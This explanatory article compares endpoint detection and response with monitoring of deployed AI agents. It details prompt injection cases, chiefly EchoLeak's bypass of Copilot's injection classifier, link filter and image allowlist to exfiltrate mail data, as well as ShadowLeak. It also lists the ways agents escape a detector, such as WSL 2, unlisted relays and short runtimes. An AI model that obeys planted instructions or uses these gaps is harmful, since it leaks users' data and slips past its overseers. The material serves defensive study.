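# Runtime detection and response for deployed AI models and agents, compared with endpoint detection

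## What does endpoint detection do, and what is new about a deployed AI system?

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is security software that records activity on a computer, searches the records for signs of an attack and lets a security team act on that computer remotely. Companies and governments run it on workstations, phones and servers, which security staff call endpoints. Many of them now also run AI models and agents. In an agent, a language model chooses actions and software tools carry them out. An agent can leak a password, delete a database or send a message in an employee's name using only software that its owner installed on purpose. How much of this EDR can catch, and what else must run beside it to catch the rest, depends on how EDR turns events into alerts and on what happens inside an AI system when it acts.

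### How EDR works

Chuvakin (2013), then an analyst at the research firm Gartner, chose the name "Endpoint Threat Detection & Response" for a group of tools from companies such as Mandiant and CrowdStrike. By 2015 the word "threat" had been dropped, leaving endpoint detection and response (EDR). Investigators used these tools to find malicious files and to follow an intruder's traces across a machine. Young's *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (2021), a memorandum from the White House budget office, set federal agencies deadlines for their EDR programmes. It describes EDR as continuous monitoring and collection of endpoint data, combined with rules-based automated response and analysis.

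A small program on each machine, called a sensor, collects data and sends it to a central server. This data is the telemetry. (Vendors also call the sensor a "host agent", which has nothing to do with AI agents.) NIAP's *PP-Module for Endpoint Detection And Response (EDR)* (2026) is a set of requirements that laboratories use to evaluate endpoint detection products for the US government. It requires the telemetry to include at least the machine's operating system version and network address, account logins, new processes, the code libraries that processes load, and the names of new files on disk.

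Products can collect much more, and Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events* illustrates the range. Sysmon is a Windows logging component that produces the same kind of records as an EDR product, though it isn't one itself. The basic event is the creation of a process (a running program). Sysmon records the process's full command line, the parent process that started it, and a cryptographic hash of the program file, which is a short value computed from the file's contents that identifies it. Because each record names a parent, the records form a tree, and an analyst can trace a strange command back to the program it came from.

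Other events record what the process did. File events cover creation, overwriting and deletion. Registry events cover changes to the database where Windows keeps its settings, which malware often edits so that it runs again when the machine restarts. Network events give the addresses and ports of a connection and the process that opened it. Domain name lookups are recorded as separate events and can be informative even when the traffic is encrypted. Memory events show one process opening another or starting a thread inside it, which are common ways to steal credentials or hide code in a trusted program. The volume of events is a constant problem, and Sysmon leaves connection records off by default because there are so many of them.

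Microsoft says that no single event shows malice by itself, so endpoint detection needs a way to turn telemetry into alerts. The older method uses signatures, which describe specific things that defenders already know to be bad. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, lists looking up file hashes against known-bad programs among the uses of Sysmon's process records. Such a lookup takes little computation and is rarely wrong, but changing one byte of the file changes the hash, and polymorphic malware alters itself from copy to copy to avoid a match. A behavioural rule instead describes how events relate, such as which program started which, or what a process did after it opened a connection. It can catch a file that nobody has seen before, but harmless software sometimes behaves the same way and triggers the rule too.

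Response is the last step. NIAP requires that analysts be able to terminate a running process and to quarantine an endpoint, either by cutting the machine off from the network (with allowlisted exceptions where needed) or by isolating the malicious file. Retrieving suspicious files for study is optional. All these controls act on a machine, a process or a file.

### A document that starts a shell

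The textbook case for a behavioural rule is a Word document that starts a shell, the program that runs typed commands. Elastic's published rule *Suspicious MS Office Child Process* detects this. Every five minutes, it searches the latest process records, which can come from Sysmon or from several commercial EDR products. It fires when any of eight Office programs and components, including Word, Excel and Outlook, has started any of more than fifty other programs, including the Windows command prompt and PowerShell.

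Almost everything in that longer list is a legitimate part of Windows. Administrators use PowerShell and *ping* every day, and a hash lookup on either would come back clean. The parent process gives the attack away. Word has almost no reason to open a command prompt, so when it does, the most likely cause is code in the document, either a malicious macro or an exploit for a flaw in Word. The rule works without knowing what the user wanted. The user may have wanted to read an invoice, and may have read it, but the commands came from whoever wrote the file. Elastic tells analysts that this activity is unlikely to be legitimate. Once they confirm an alert, it instructs them to isolate the machine, stop the suspicious processes and reset any passwords the attacker could have reached.

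Microsoft lists Office programs creating other processes among the behaviours attackers commonly exploit, and Windows has a setting that blocks it. But a hardening guide published by Tenable, another security company, warns that some business applications open a command prompt or PowerShell from Office for harmless reasons. The guide therefore recommends that administrators at least log the behaviour, and leaves blocking optional. Elastic's rule also makes an exception for Outlook opening a Windows search panel. Security teams can manage these exceptions because the list stays short.

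### Models, agents and tools

A language model on its own does very little to the machine it runs on. A server program holds the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), and each run of the model, called an inference, turns an input text into an output text. The input, called the context, contains the deployer's instructions, the user's request, any documents the software has looked up, and the conversation so far. The model keeps no memory between inferences, so the software around it has to supply everything relevant each time. A chatbot's output goes to a person, who decides what to do about it.

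In an agent, the model's output goes to a program. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of how to find unapproved agents on company computers, defines an agent as software that reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a shell, the file system or a browser. The definition covers both a commercial coding assistant and a home-made script of a few dozen lines.

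Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise a ticket in Jira, a system for tracking work. The agent program puts the request and descriptions of the available tools into the context, then runs an inference. The output is a tool call, a structured request to fetch that ticket. Ordinary code reads the tool call, fetches the ticket and appends its text to the context. The program then runs a second inference on the longer context. This may produce another tool call, such as a web search or a shell command. The loop repeats until the model produces an answer without a tool call. Everything from the employee's request to that answer is one session.

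The code around the model, not the model itself, opens files and connections, so the operating system and any EDR sensor attached to it deal only with that code.

Agents usually reach tools written by other people through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP *host* is the application that contains the agent, such as the code editor Cursor, and an MCP *server* is a program that offers it tools, such as database queries or file access. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the system Uber built to watch its own agents, reports that one public directory listed over 16,800 MCP servers in 2025. Third parties or volunteers run many of the servers that companies connect to. A server can be remote, or the host can start it as a process on the same computer. A server started this way runs with the permissions of the user's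 account, as Canale and Soulis note from the MCP documentation. An agent on a workstation is therefore often a small tree of processes: the host, the MCP servers it has started, and the shells and browsers it controls.

The loop has a weakness that ordinary programs mostly lack. The model receives instructions and data as one stretch of text, and nothing reliably stops it from treating a sentence in the data as an instruction. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in material that the model will read. In the Jira case, the attacker would only need to be able to write in the ticket. Li and colleagues use the same request to illustrate what a detector should notice. The user asks for a summary, but the agent reads SSH keys (files that let their holder log in to other machines) and makes a web request. If a planted sentence caused this, the attack would need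 no macro or malicious file, and every step would still be a well-formed tool call, executed by approved software under the employee's own account.

Agents can also do damage without an attacker. Li and colleagues count both unintentional and malicious exposure of company data among the main risks.

### Three places to run one

How much of all this an organisation can watch depends on whose machines the parts run on.

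In the simplest arrangement, the organisation runs a model on its own server. Staff or customers send requests over the network and get text back. The security team can put an EDR sensor on that server as on any other, and can also change the serving software, for example to log prompts and outputs.

An agent on a workstation is more spread out. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor run the loop and many of the tools on the employee's computer, with the employee's privileges, while inference usually happens at a model provider, over an encrypted connection. Inference can also happen on the computer itself, where a local runtime such as Ollama serves the model on a local port and no model traffic leaves the machine. An EDR sensor on the workstation is well placed to record the agent's actions but poorly placed to capture the reasons for them.

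When a software vendor hosts an agent, the customer has no machine to put a sensor on. GitHub's cloud coding agent, for example, edits files and runs tests in a cloud environment. Canale and Soulis exclude such agents from their study because these agents leave no footprint on the laptop. The customer depends on whatever records the vendor provides and on traces in the systems the agent touched. An agent on a workstation can also call an MCP server that a vendor runs, and the workstation's sensor can't observe the work done on that server.

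### The assumption behind EDR

Behavioural detection assumes that a program's harmful behaviour differs visibly from its normal behaviour. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, for example, says that Microsoft's blocking rules target, among other things, "deviations from typical application behavior". The assumption suits Word well because Word normally does a narrow range of things. But a coding agent's normal behaviour is about as broad as a developer's. It opens shells, installs packages, reads configuration files and calls web services all day, because developers use it for that. If the parent process were a coding agent instead of Word, a rule like Elastic's would fire on ordinary work, and its exceptions would have to cover most of what the agent does.

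Li and colleagues give the example of an agent writing a file. EDR records the write but not the prompt behind it or the tools the model called, and the same kind of write could be part of stealing credentials or saving a configuration file. The distance between what someone asked of an agent and the system events that follow is called the semantic gap. CrowdStrike's *Introduction to AIDR* similarly says that EDR cannot determine whether a prompt contains malicious instructions. CrowdStrike has an interest in this conclusion because it sells both EDR and a product for AI systems, but the point follows from what the sensors collect.

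Canale and Soulis argue that a detector cannot even recognise an agent from its behaviour alone, because every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program talking to a service that has nothing to do with AI. An administrator's automation script also holds a connection to a remote service and runs commands, just as an agent does. In their view, a detector must identify the software or the service at the other end.

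The assumption didn't always hold for ordinary software either. Intruders have long used PowerShell and other tools that belong on the machine, and Microsoft notes in its Sysmon guidance that common behaviour can still be unsafe. The assumption still holds for some of what an agent does. If an agent downloads known malware or injects code into another process, the usual signatures and rules apply, whether a person or an agent gave the order. Detection is harder when harmful and useful sessions consist of the same sorts of events. A detector then also needs the prompts and tool calls, which developers have tried to collect at hooks in the agent's loop, at gateways that relay its traffic, and in the operating system's kernel through a technique called eBPF.

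Such systems have names modelled on EDR. HiddenLayer (2024) was selling "AI Detection & Response" eighteen months before CrowdStrike (2025) announced that it would buy the start-up Pangea and "pioneer the category". Another vendor, Zenity, says the term deliberately parallels EDR. The full name of Uber's *ADR* is "Agentic AI Detection and Response", according to its public code repository. Gen Digital's *The Missing Security Layer for Agentic AI* uses the same initials for "Agent Detection and Response", and it is unclear who used them first.

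## What does an AI system look like to an endpoint sensor?

An EDR sensor on a server that hosts a language model has little to record. The serving software starts once, loads the weights into memory, opens a network port and may then run for weeks as a single process. When a request arrives, the process computes for a few seconds and sends text back. It normally starts no other programs and writes no files except logs. A request for a recipe and a request for help with ransomware therefore leave much the same trace in the operating system.

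The sensor can help protect the server from intruders. Serving software has flaws like any other software, but it normally starts no other programs, so behavioural rules for it are easy to write. If it opens a shell, or if an unfamiliar program starts copying the weight files, an analyst has good reason to look. The sensor doesn't help monitor what people ask the model or what the model answers, because process and file records don't contain that text.

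### An agent on a workstation

An endpoint sensor can record plenty of activity from a coding agent on a workstation, but nearly all of it looks normal. Canale and Soulis examined the traces of two agents on one Windows laptop. Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, left evidence in every layer they checked: a recognisable install path, the shells it ran, a connection to Anthropic's address range, an editor extension, configuration folders and a project history. The other agent, a short Python script they had written themselves, left only a connection and a shell. Both came from *python.exe*, which also runs every other Python script on the machine.

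A valid digital signature may not identify an agent's publisher or show what the agent is doing. Many commercial agents run inside a program that someone else published, such as the part of the VS Code editor that runs extensions, and the signature identifies only the publisher of that host program. The network connection is often hard to interpret too, because the traffic is encrypted and many model providers sit behind content-delivery networks, whose addresses also serve unrelated websites. Some tools leave no process record, because an agent can edit a file or make a web request from within its own process without starting a shell.

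A local AI agent is still a program that the operating system can see, and an endpoint sensor can usually record its shells and connections. *The CISO Guide to Endpoint Control and Prevention (ECP)*, from the industry newsletter Software Analyst, therefore slightly overstates how much has changed when it argues that EDR worked because anything dangerous had to run as a program the operating system could see.

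### An agent on someone else's servers

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that runs on Microsoft's servers and can read a user's mail and files. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security built a working attack that made Copilot leak that data. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the research team's own account of the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. "Zero-click" means the victim doesn't have to open or click anything the attacker sends.

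Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack step by step in *EchoLeak*. The attacker sends an employee an email with no attachment or malware. It contains instructions for Copilot worded as an ordinary business request to the human reader, which gets it past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, follows the planted instructions and writes confidential data into a web address in its answer.

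Two more safeguards should have stopped the data from leaving. Copilot's output filter removed ordinary links but missed links that put the address on a separate line. The attacker could use such an address as the source of an image, which the chat window loads without a click. The window blocked images from domains that weren't on an approved list, so the attacker routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service that was on it. The service then fetched the attacker's address, which contained the confidential data.

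Almost all of this happened on Microsoft's servers, where Copilot retrieved the email, followed the instructions and composed the answer. Only the request for the image came from the employee's computer, where an EDR sensor could have recorded Outlook, Teams or a browser connecting to a Microsoft Teams address. Office software makes such connections all day, so a rule that raised an alert for each one would be useless.

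Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June, Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. This is fair in that it worked on a production system, but the known attack was a demonstration by researchers.

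A related flaw called ShadowLeak is a clearer example of data leaving without touching the endpoint. It affected ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web from OpenAI's servers, when a user had connected it to Gmail. An attacker could send an email with hidden text instructing the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit the attacker's URL with that data included in it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that because the request came from the service, it could be absent from both the user's browser and the company's endpoint telemetry. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and again there was no known campaign against real victims.

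In Help Net Security's *Mitiga unveils Agentic Runtime Security for cloud, SaaS, identity, and AI protection* (2026), Ofer Maor, technology chief of the security company Mitiga, says that customers of hosted services have no operating system to instrument and that their only signal is the audit trail the platform produces. Mitiga sells detection based on such logs, but his description of the constraint is accurate.

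### The semantic gap

An agent's log and the operating system's records describe the same work in different terms. When the log contains one line, "run the tests", the operating system might record a shell, a package manager, a test runner and whatever helper programs those start. Sysdig, which sells a product that records both, says the kernel (the core of the operating system) shows about seven processes for every action in an agent's log. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026) reports this as an early finding from that product, without saying which agents or tasks it covers. The ratio surely varies a lot between a documentation task and a large software build.

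An analyst who has only the system events must infer the request from them. Suppose an agent reads a file that holds a database password and then opens an encrypted connection. This is legitimate if a developer asked why the application can't reach its database. It is theft if the developer asked the agent to correct spelling in a help page, and a hidden comment on that page told it to collect passwords. The process and the file are the same in both cases. The destination of the connection might reveal the theft, but an attacker can send data through a service that developers use every day, such as a code-hosting site.

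In this example, part of the semantic gap is between the user's request and the tool calls, and only the agent's context can show whether a call followed from the request. Another part is between a tool call and what the machine then did. An agent may call a tool to run a build script, and the script may do something that its name doesn't suggest. The operating system's log records this better than the agent's log does. A detector that reads only prompts and tool calls can therefore miss harm that an ordinary EDR sensor would catch.

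Some information an analyst needs is in neither the agent's log nor the kernel record. Sysdig gives the example of an agent that reads a stored credential. The event is noise if the credential opens a test environment, but an incident if it gives administrative access to production systems. The two reads may look identical in both records, so a detector also needs data on what each credential can access.

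### Behavioural twins

Before anyone can ask what an agent was meant to do, they have to know that a given process is an agent. Canale and Soulis's argument about behavioural twins concerns this earlier step, and they also give it in exact form. They describe everything observable about a running program *p* as a pair:

*x*(*p*) = (*β*(*p*), *ι*(*p*))

The identity *ι*(*p*) consists of strings that name a particular product or service: the publisher in a signature, a package name, and the host name or address range at the other end of a connection. The behaviour *β*(*p*) is everything else, including the shape of the process tree, file activity, and the number, timing and volume of connections. Names of generic components such as *cmd.exe* or *python.exe* count as behaviour because they indicate the kind of work a process does, not the product it belongs to.

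Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins if *β*(*a*) = *β*(*b*) and *ι*(*a*) ≠ *ι*(*b*). Any detector *f* that uses only *β* receives the same input for both, so it returns the same answer, *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*). If *a* is an agent and *b* isn't, *f* either misses the agent or raises a false alarm on its twin.

Canale and Soulis call this statement trivial, and mathematically it is. How much it matters in practice depends on whether twins exist. They are easy to build by pointing an agent's connection at a public index of software packages instead of a model provider. Ordinary tools also come close to being twins. For example, the command *npm install*, which JavaScript developers run routinely, downloads packages over an encrypted connection and runs their installation scripts in a shell.

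The paper concedes that real agents and real automation aren't exact twins, and that a richer behavioural detector might separate them. Models usually stream an answer in small pieces as they generate it, which gives the traffic a distinctive rhythm. An agent also tends to start its next command just after an answer ends. The paper's definition of behaviour includes timing and volume, so its argument doesn't rule out a detector that uses them. Canale and Soulis cite a study that used encrypted traffic to identify which agent had produced it, with an F1 score of 0.866 (the score combines missed and false detections, and 1 is perfect). That approach needs a place to capture the traffic and models trained on each agent, and it doesn't identify the process or user responsible. Still, the study is evidence that the twin argument applies most strongly to simple rules about processes and connections.

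### A test on one workstation

Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source Windows program that identifies AI tools and is meant to scan each laptop once an hour. It reads the process table, open connections, the registry and configuration folders, and compares them with a catalogue of 39 AI tools and 184 entries for services that provide or relay models. Its main rule for detecting an agent without a product name is that the process connects to a known model service and has a shell or interpreter among its child or grandchild processes. When the program finds an unapproved tool, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge but does not block anything.

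Agent Detector has to identify who is at the other end of a connection to recognise a model service. This is simple for providers that publish address ranges reserved for their service, as Anthropic and some others do. For providers on shared networks, the program relies on the Windows DNS cache, a temporary record of recently looked-up domain names. If the machine has just looked up a model provider's name and received an address, a connection to that address probably goes to that provider.

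The test used 12 synthetic agents in three programming languages. Most of them kept a connection to a real service, contacted it every five seconds with an invalid key, and ran a harmless shell command each time. They never received any model output, but their footprint on the machine resembled a real agent's. The test also included three AI components that weren't agents in themselves, such as an MCP server on its own, and nine benign workloads. Three of the nine were twins of test agents, five were developer chores such as *npm install* or building a program, and the last was a loop of version-control commands that had inherited a setting used by AI tools. Canale and Soulis ran everything five times on one laptop with an ordinary user's rights, and five more times with administrator rights.

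The paper compared Agent Detector with a signature detector, which looked for the file names of known AI tools, and with two behavioural rules. The narrow rule flagged an interpreter, such as Python, that had an encrypted web connection and a shell among its descendants. The broad rule flagged any process that had both. The table shows the outcome in most of the five runs with ordinary rights.

| Detector | Agents flagged (of 12) | Benign workloads flagged (of 9) | AI components flagged (of 3) |
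|---|---|---|---|
| Signature detector | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow behavioural rule | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Broad behavioural rule | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and *npm install*. They missed an agent whose model ran on the same machine, because it had no outside connection, and an agent that controlled a browser instead of a shell. The narrow rule also missed an agent whose interpreter had been renamed. Outside the planned workloads, the broad rule flagged the VS Code editor and Windows Explorer because both hold encrypted connections and start shells. It also correctly flagged Claude Code for the same reason.

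The paper gives reasons to discount Agent Detector's perfect scores heavily. It detected two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs. An earlier version wrongly flagged the version-control loop and missed every agent that used a provider on a shared network, and Canale and Soulis corrected both errors after seeing them in this same test. They also scanned each agent within seconds of starting it, when its traces were freshest. The detectors' confidence intervals overlap because there are so few cases, and the precision of the behavioural rules depends on how many twins the test contains. The test does support the claim that simple structural rules fail on twins in practice as well as in theory.

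Further trials showed where Agent Detector itself fails:

- An agent that ran for five seconds had gone before the scan. The program missed it every time.
- An agent that opened a connection only now and then appeared in 15 of 40 scans at random moments, or a little more than one in three.
- An agent inside WSL 2, which runs Linux in a virtual machine under Windows, was invisible because its processes and connections don't appear in the Windows tables.
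- An agent that reached its model through an unlisted relay escaped too, since nothing identified the relay as a model service.

The DNS cache was also a weakness. Agents on shared networks kept their connections open for a full six-minute trial, but Agent Detector could not attribute any of them after 295 seconds because the cached names had expired. An hourly scan would usually miss such an agent.

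Some of these failures come from scanning at intervals, so they wouldn't affect EDR, which records continuously. Canale and Soulis point out that a rule on ordinary telemetry could look for a process that resolves a model provider's name and then starts a shell. Such a rule, which they didn't test, would catch short-lived agents without depending on the cache. Continuous recording on the Windows side wouldn't help with WSL 2 or the unlisted relay.

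### What EDR makers say

Elia Zaitsev, CrowdStrike's technology chief, says in CSO Online's *Runtime* (2026) that existing EDR tools already capture the kinds of behaviour needed to track agents. CrowdStrike's product links its records into a graph, which an analyst can use to trace a suspicious connection back to the agent that started the chain of events. A company can then apply stricter rules to a program when an agent is controlling it than when a person is.

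He goes further in TechSpective's *The Agentic Threat Surface Already Has A Defense* (2026), arguing that what matters is whether the company lets a hijacked agent connect to an untrusted server, not whether the agent intends to. Models are hard to predict, he says, but an agent has to act to cause damage, and EDR software that can trace and block actions before they run has existed for more than fifteen years.

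The claim about tracing is sound, as an accident in Canale and Soulis's experiment illustrates. They used an AI coding agent to run their tests, and in an early run Agent Detector attributed a test MCP server to that agent. The attribution spoiled the measurement but was correct, because the coding agent was the server's ancestor in the process tree. The claim about blocking is also right for actions that no agent should ever take. If company policy forbids agents from reading the browser's saved passwords, a sensor can enforce that without any information about the prompt.

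Zaitsev's argument is weaker where the same action is right for one request and wrong for another. A company can't stop a coding agent from reading configuration files or contacting a code-hosting site, because the agent needs to do both for its work. The argument also depends on the action happening where a sensor can record it. In EchoLeak, the only action on the employee's machine was loading an image from an approved domain. Zaitsev gives no detection rates for agents in either interview, and he tells CSO Online that EDR is a last safety net and that companies still want the other layers.

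CrowdStrike's own marketing makes weaker claims for EDR than he does. On a page for its AI product, the company says endpoint tools "were never designed to understand what an AI model should or shouldn't do". On 1 September 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) introduced Falcon Guardian, a product for securing agents on the endpoint. The launch material says traditional tools were not designed to connect an agent's activity with the system actions it triggers. Three weeks before the launch, its competitor Palo Alto Networks, which also sells EDR, published *Your EDR is Blind to the Agentic Frontier* (2026).

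These statements conflict less than they seem. EDR records much of what a local agent does and can often identify the agent responsible, but without the agent's context it can't determine whether an action served the user. Each company has a commercial reason to stress one of these points. CrowdStrike has reasons to stress both, since it wants customers to keep its sensor and buy an addition to it.

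### Finding an agent and judging it

Vendors have made most progress on finding agents. Canale and Soulis, citing Microsoft's documentation, report that Microsoft Defender for Endpoint now discovers AI agents on company machines by observing their running processes. It counts each combination of user, device and agent type separately. Microsoft's administration console, in a public preview, lists named products such as ChatGPT Desktop, Ollama and Claude Desktop, and can block one of them. Because discovery works from a list, it does not cover home-made scripts. Employees are not notified of the scans.

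CrowdStrike's sensor detects more than 1,800 AI applications across nearly 160 million installations, according to Techzine's *CrowdStrike Falcon update makes the endpoint the hub for AI security*. The article also describes agents' behaviour as virtually indistinguishable from legitimate user activity. These claims are consistent, because recognising Claude Code by its name and install path is much easier than deciding whether it should have run a particular shell command.

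An inventory helps a security team because the team can't apply a policy to agents it doesn't know about, and an unapproved agent may be a problem whatever it does. But people can easily infer too much from an inventory. When Canale and Soulis scanned with administrator rights, they found two background services marked "active" that run whether or not anyone uses the AI products they belong to. Agent Detector also can't assess an agent's conduct, because it never reads prompts or conversations, to protect employees' privacy.

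When a detector can obtain identity, it can tell twins apart to find agents, but identity doesn't show whether an agent is following its user or an attacker. Two sessions of the same coding agent on the same laptop can have the same processes, file reads and connections, even if the agent is following the developer in one and a comment that an attacker planted in the code in the other. Both *β* and *ι* are equal across the sessions, so even a detector that has both must treat the sessions alike. The sessions differ in the text that the model received.

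Like the original argument, this extension is limited because exact matches may be rare. A hijacked agent may well contact an address it has never used or read a file unrelated to the project, and an EDR rule might catch that. Canale and Soulis's test can't show how often real attacks are this conspicuous, because every command their agents ran was harmless.

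## Why does it matter that a model's output varies from run to run?

An agent can behave differently in two sessions even when the model receives exactly the same text. Most software does the same thing when given the same inputs. EDR analysts rely on this when they match events to a known pattern, compare a program's behavior with its past behavior, or run a suspicious file again on an isolated machine to see what it does, so all three methods work less well on an agent.

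### How a model picks each token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model scores every token in a fixed vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A program called the decoder turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token. The decoder adds that token to the context, and the model computes new scores for the next step.

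If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that the operator can usually choose. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the token with the highest score, and a high one spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this through for a toy customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, each of which stands for an action. The scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

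| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At a temperature of 1, this agent looks up the order in slightly under two thirds of runs and does something else in the rest, even though the customer's message is the same every time and nothing has malfunctioned. In a real system, an action's name takes up several tokens, and sampling the first token where the possible names differ selects the action in the same way.

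At temperature zero, the decoder always picks the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. Operators often have good reasons to avoid this setting. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on 500 software-repair tasks, ten times in each of twelve configurations. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero. Another, Devstral-2, did about equally well at zero and at its usual setting of 0.2.

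Even at temperature zero, the share of tasks that the model Qwen3-32B solved ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% across ten supposedly identical runs with one agent program. Some of that variation could come from the tools and the test environment, but some of it comes from the inference itself.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same output

Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In an extreme case, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because rounding removes the 0.1. It gives 0.1 if the two large numbers cancel first.

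A model server processes many customers' requests together in a batch because this is much faster. Low-level GPU routines, called kernels, add numbers in an order that depends partly on the batch size, which varies with how busy the server is. The same request can therefore get slightly different scores at different times. This rarely matters unless two tokens are almost tied for the highest score. But once one token changes, the model computes every later token from a different context.

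Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) demonstrates this on a large open model, Qwen3-235B. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and collected 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

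The researchers then replaced the kernels with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard kernels and 42 seconds with the best version of the new ones.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM-42* that two widely used serving systems, vLLM and SGLang, have since adopted this approach. On a shared server, they measured 931 tokens per second for eleven simultaneous requests in the normal mode. When one of the eleven needed repeatable output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415. They suspect this slowdown is why operators mostly keep deterministic inference for debugging and verification. Their alternative, also called LLM-42, generates tokens at normal speed, recomputes them in batches of fixed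 shape and discards everything after a mismatch, so only the requests that need repeatability require the extra work.

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared 32,640 token choices from a very small model, run alone and in a batch of 32. Batching changed 62 of them (0.19%), and in every case the top two token scores had been within 0.05 of each other. Repeating the runs without batching changed none. If tokens changed independently at that rate, a 1,000-token answer would have about an 85% chance of at least one change.

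Calculating in 32-bit precision removed the flips in the tests but required roughly double the memory and computation. The effect also happened to vanish at some text lengths. In one lower-precision format, sequences of 512 tokens gave identical scores at every batch size tested, while sequences of 384 tokens did not. A security team that tests its deployment at only one length could easily wrongly conclude that it is deterministic.

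### Patterns and baselines

Variation in an agent's actions matters more to a detector than variation in its prose. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, and ran each task ten times per model at temperature 1. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so the differences between runs came from the models.

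The study compared the 1,140 traces at three levels. The sequence of tool names was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87 between two runs of the same task (1 means identical). The arguments, the values the agent passed to each tool, overlapped less, at 0.69. The final answers matched word for word in fewer than 5% of cases. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced, so the exact figures may not apply to current agents.

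Because a model's wording varies from run to run, a signature for that wording would miss most repeats of the same behaviour. Unlike polymorphic malware, an agent changes its wording even when nobody is trying to evade detection. It may also vary its commands, deleting a folder with a shell command in one session and with a line of Python in the next. Signatures work somewhat better on the text an agent *reads*, because an instruction planted in an email is the same in every copy until the attacker rewrites it, which is easy to do.

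Comparing a run with a baseline looks more promising, because the order of tools is stable. Yagubyan found that 60% of divergences began in the first two steps, and suggests that a monitor could check just those steps against a reference run. This makes sense for reliability but is a poor plan for security, because an injected instruction takes effect only after the agent reads it, which may be at the tenth step.

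The study also found that variation in arguments didn't predict whether the agent failed its task, and calls such variation benign. But nobody was attacking these agents. The recipient of an email is an argument, and a session that sends a report to an attacker can have the same tool sequence as one that sends it to the user's manager. A security baseline therefore has to cover arguments, even though they are the noisier part of the record. Arguments varied more when the request was vague, with an overlap of 0.52 on tasks like "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", compared with 0.72 on clearly specified ones.

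### When the model or the prompt changes

A baseline also goes out of date. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) uses the term "behavioral drift" for unintended changes in a hosted model that break behavior an application relies on. Providers can change the weights, safety policies or serving software without changing the address or model name.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 model endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months to measure how often they change. Each query asked for a single token and the probabilities behind it, and a statistical test checked for shifts. The study found 37 likely changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, which a customer might reasonably expect to stay the same. Two providers declined to give details when asked. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a cheaper test, tried on 131 endpoints,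 that needs no access to the model's internals. Both methods can detect a shift in a model's outputs, but not whether the change made the model easier to hijack.

The operator of an agent can cause drift without changing the model. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained for six weeks that its quality had dropped. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three product changes were the cause and that the model weights were unaffected. The first change lowered the default for how much the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic introduced it on 4 March and reversed it on 7 April, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. The second was a caching bug. The third was an instruction to be less wordy, which was in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions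 to the model) from 16 to 20 April.

Anthropic says that the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, and that at first neither its own use of the product nor its tests reproduced the problems. A customer's security team would have had much less information than Anthropic, which had access to the model, the code and the history of changes.

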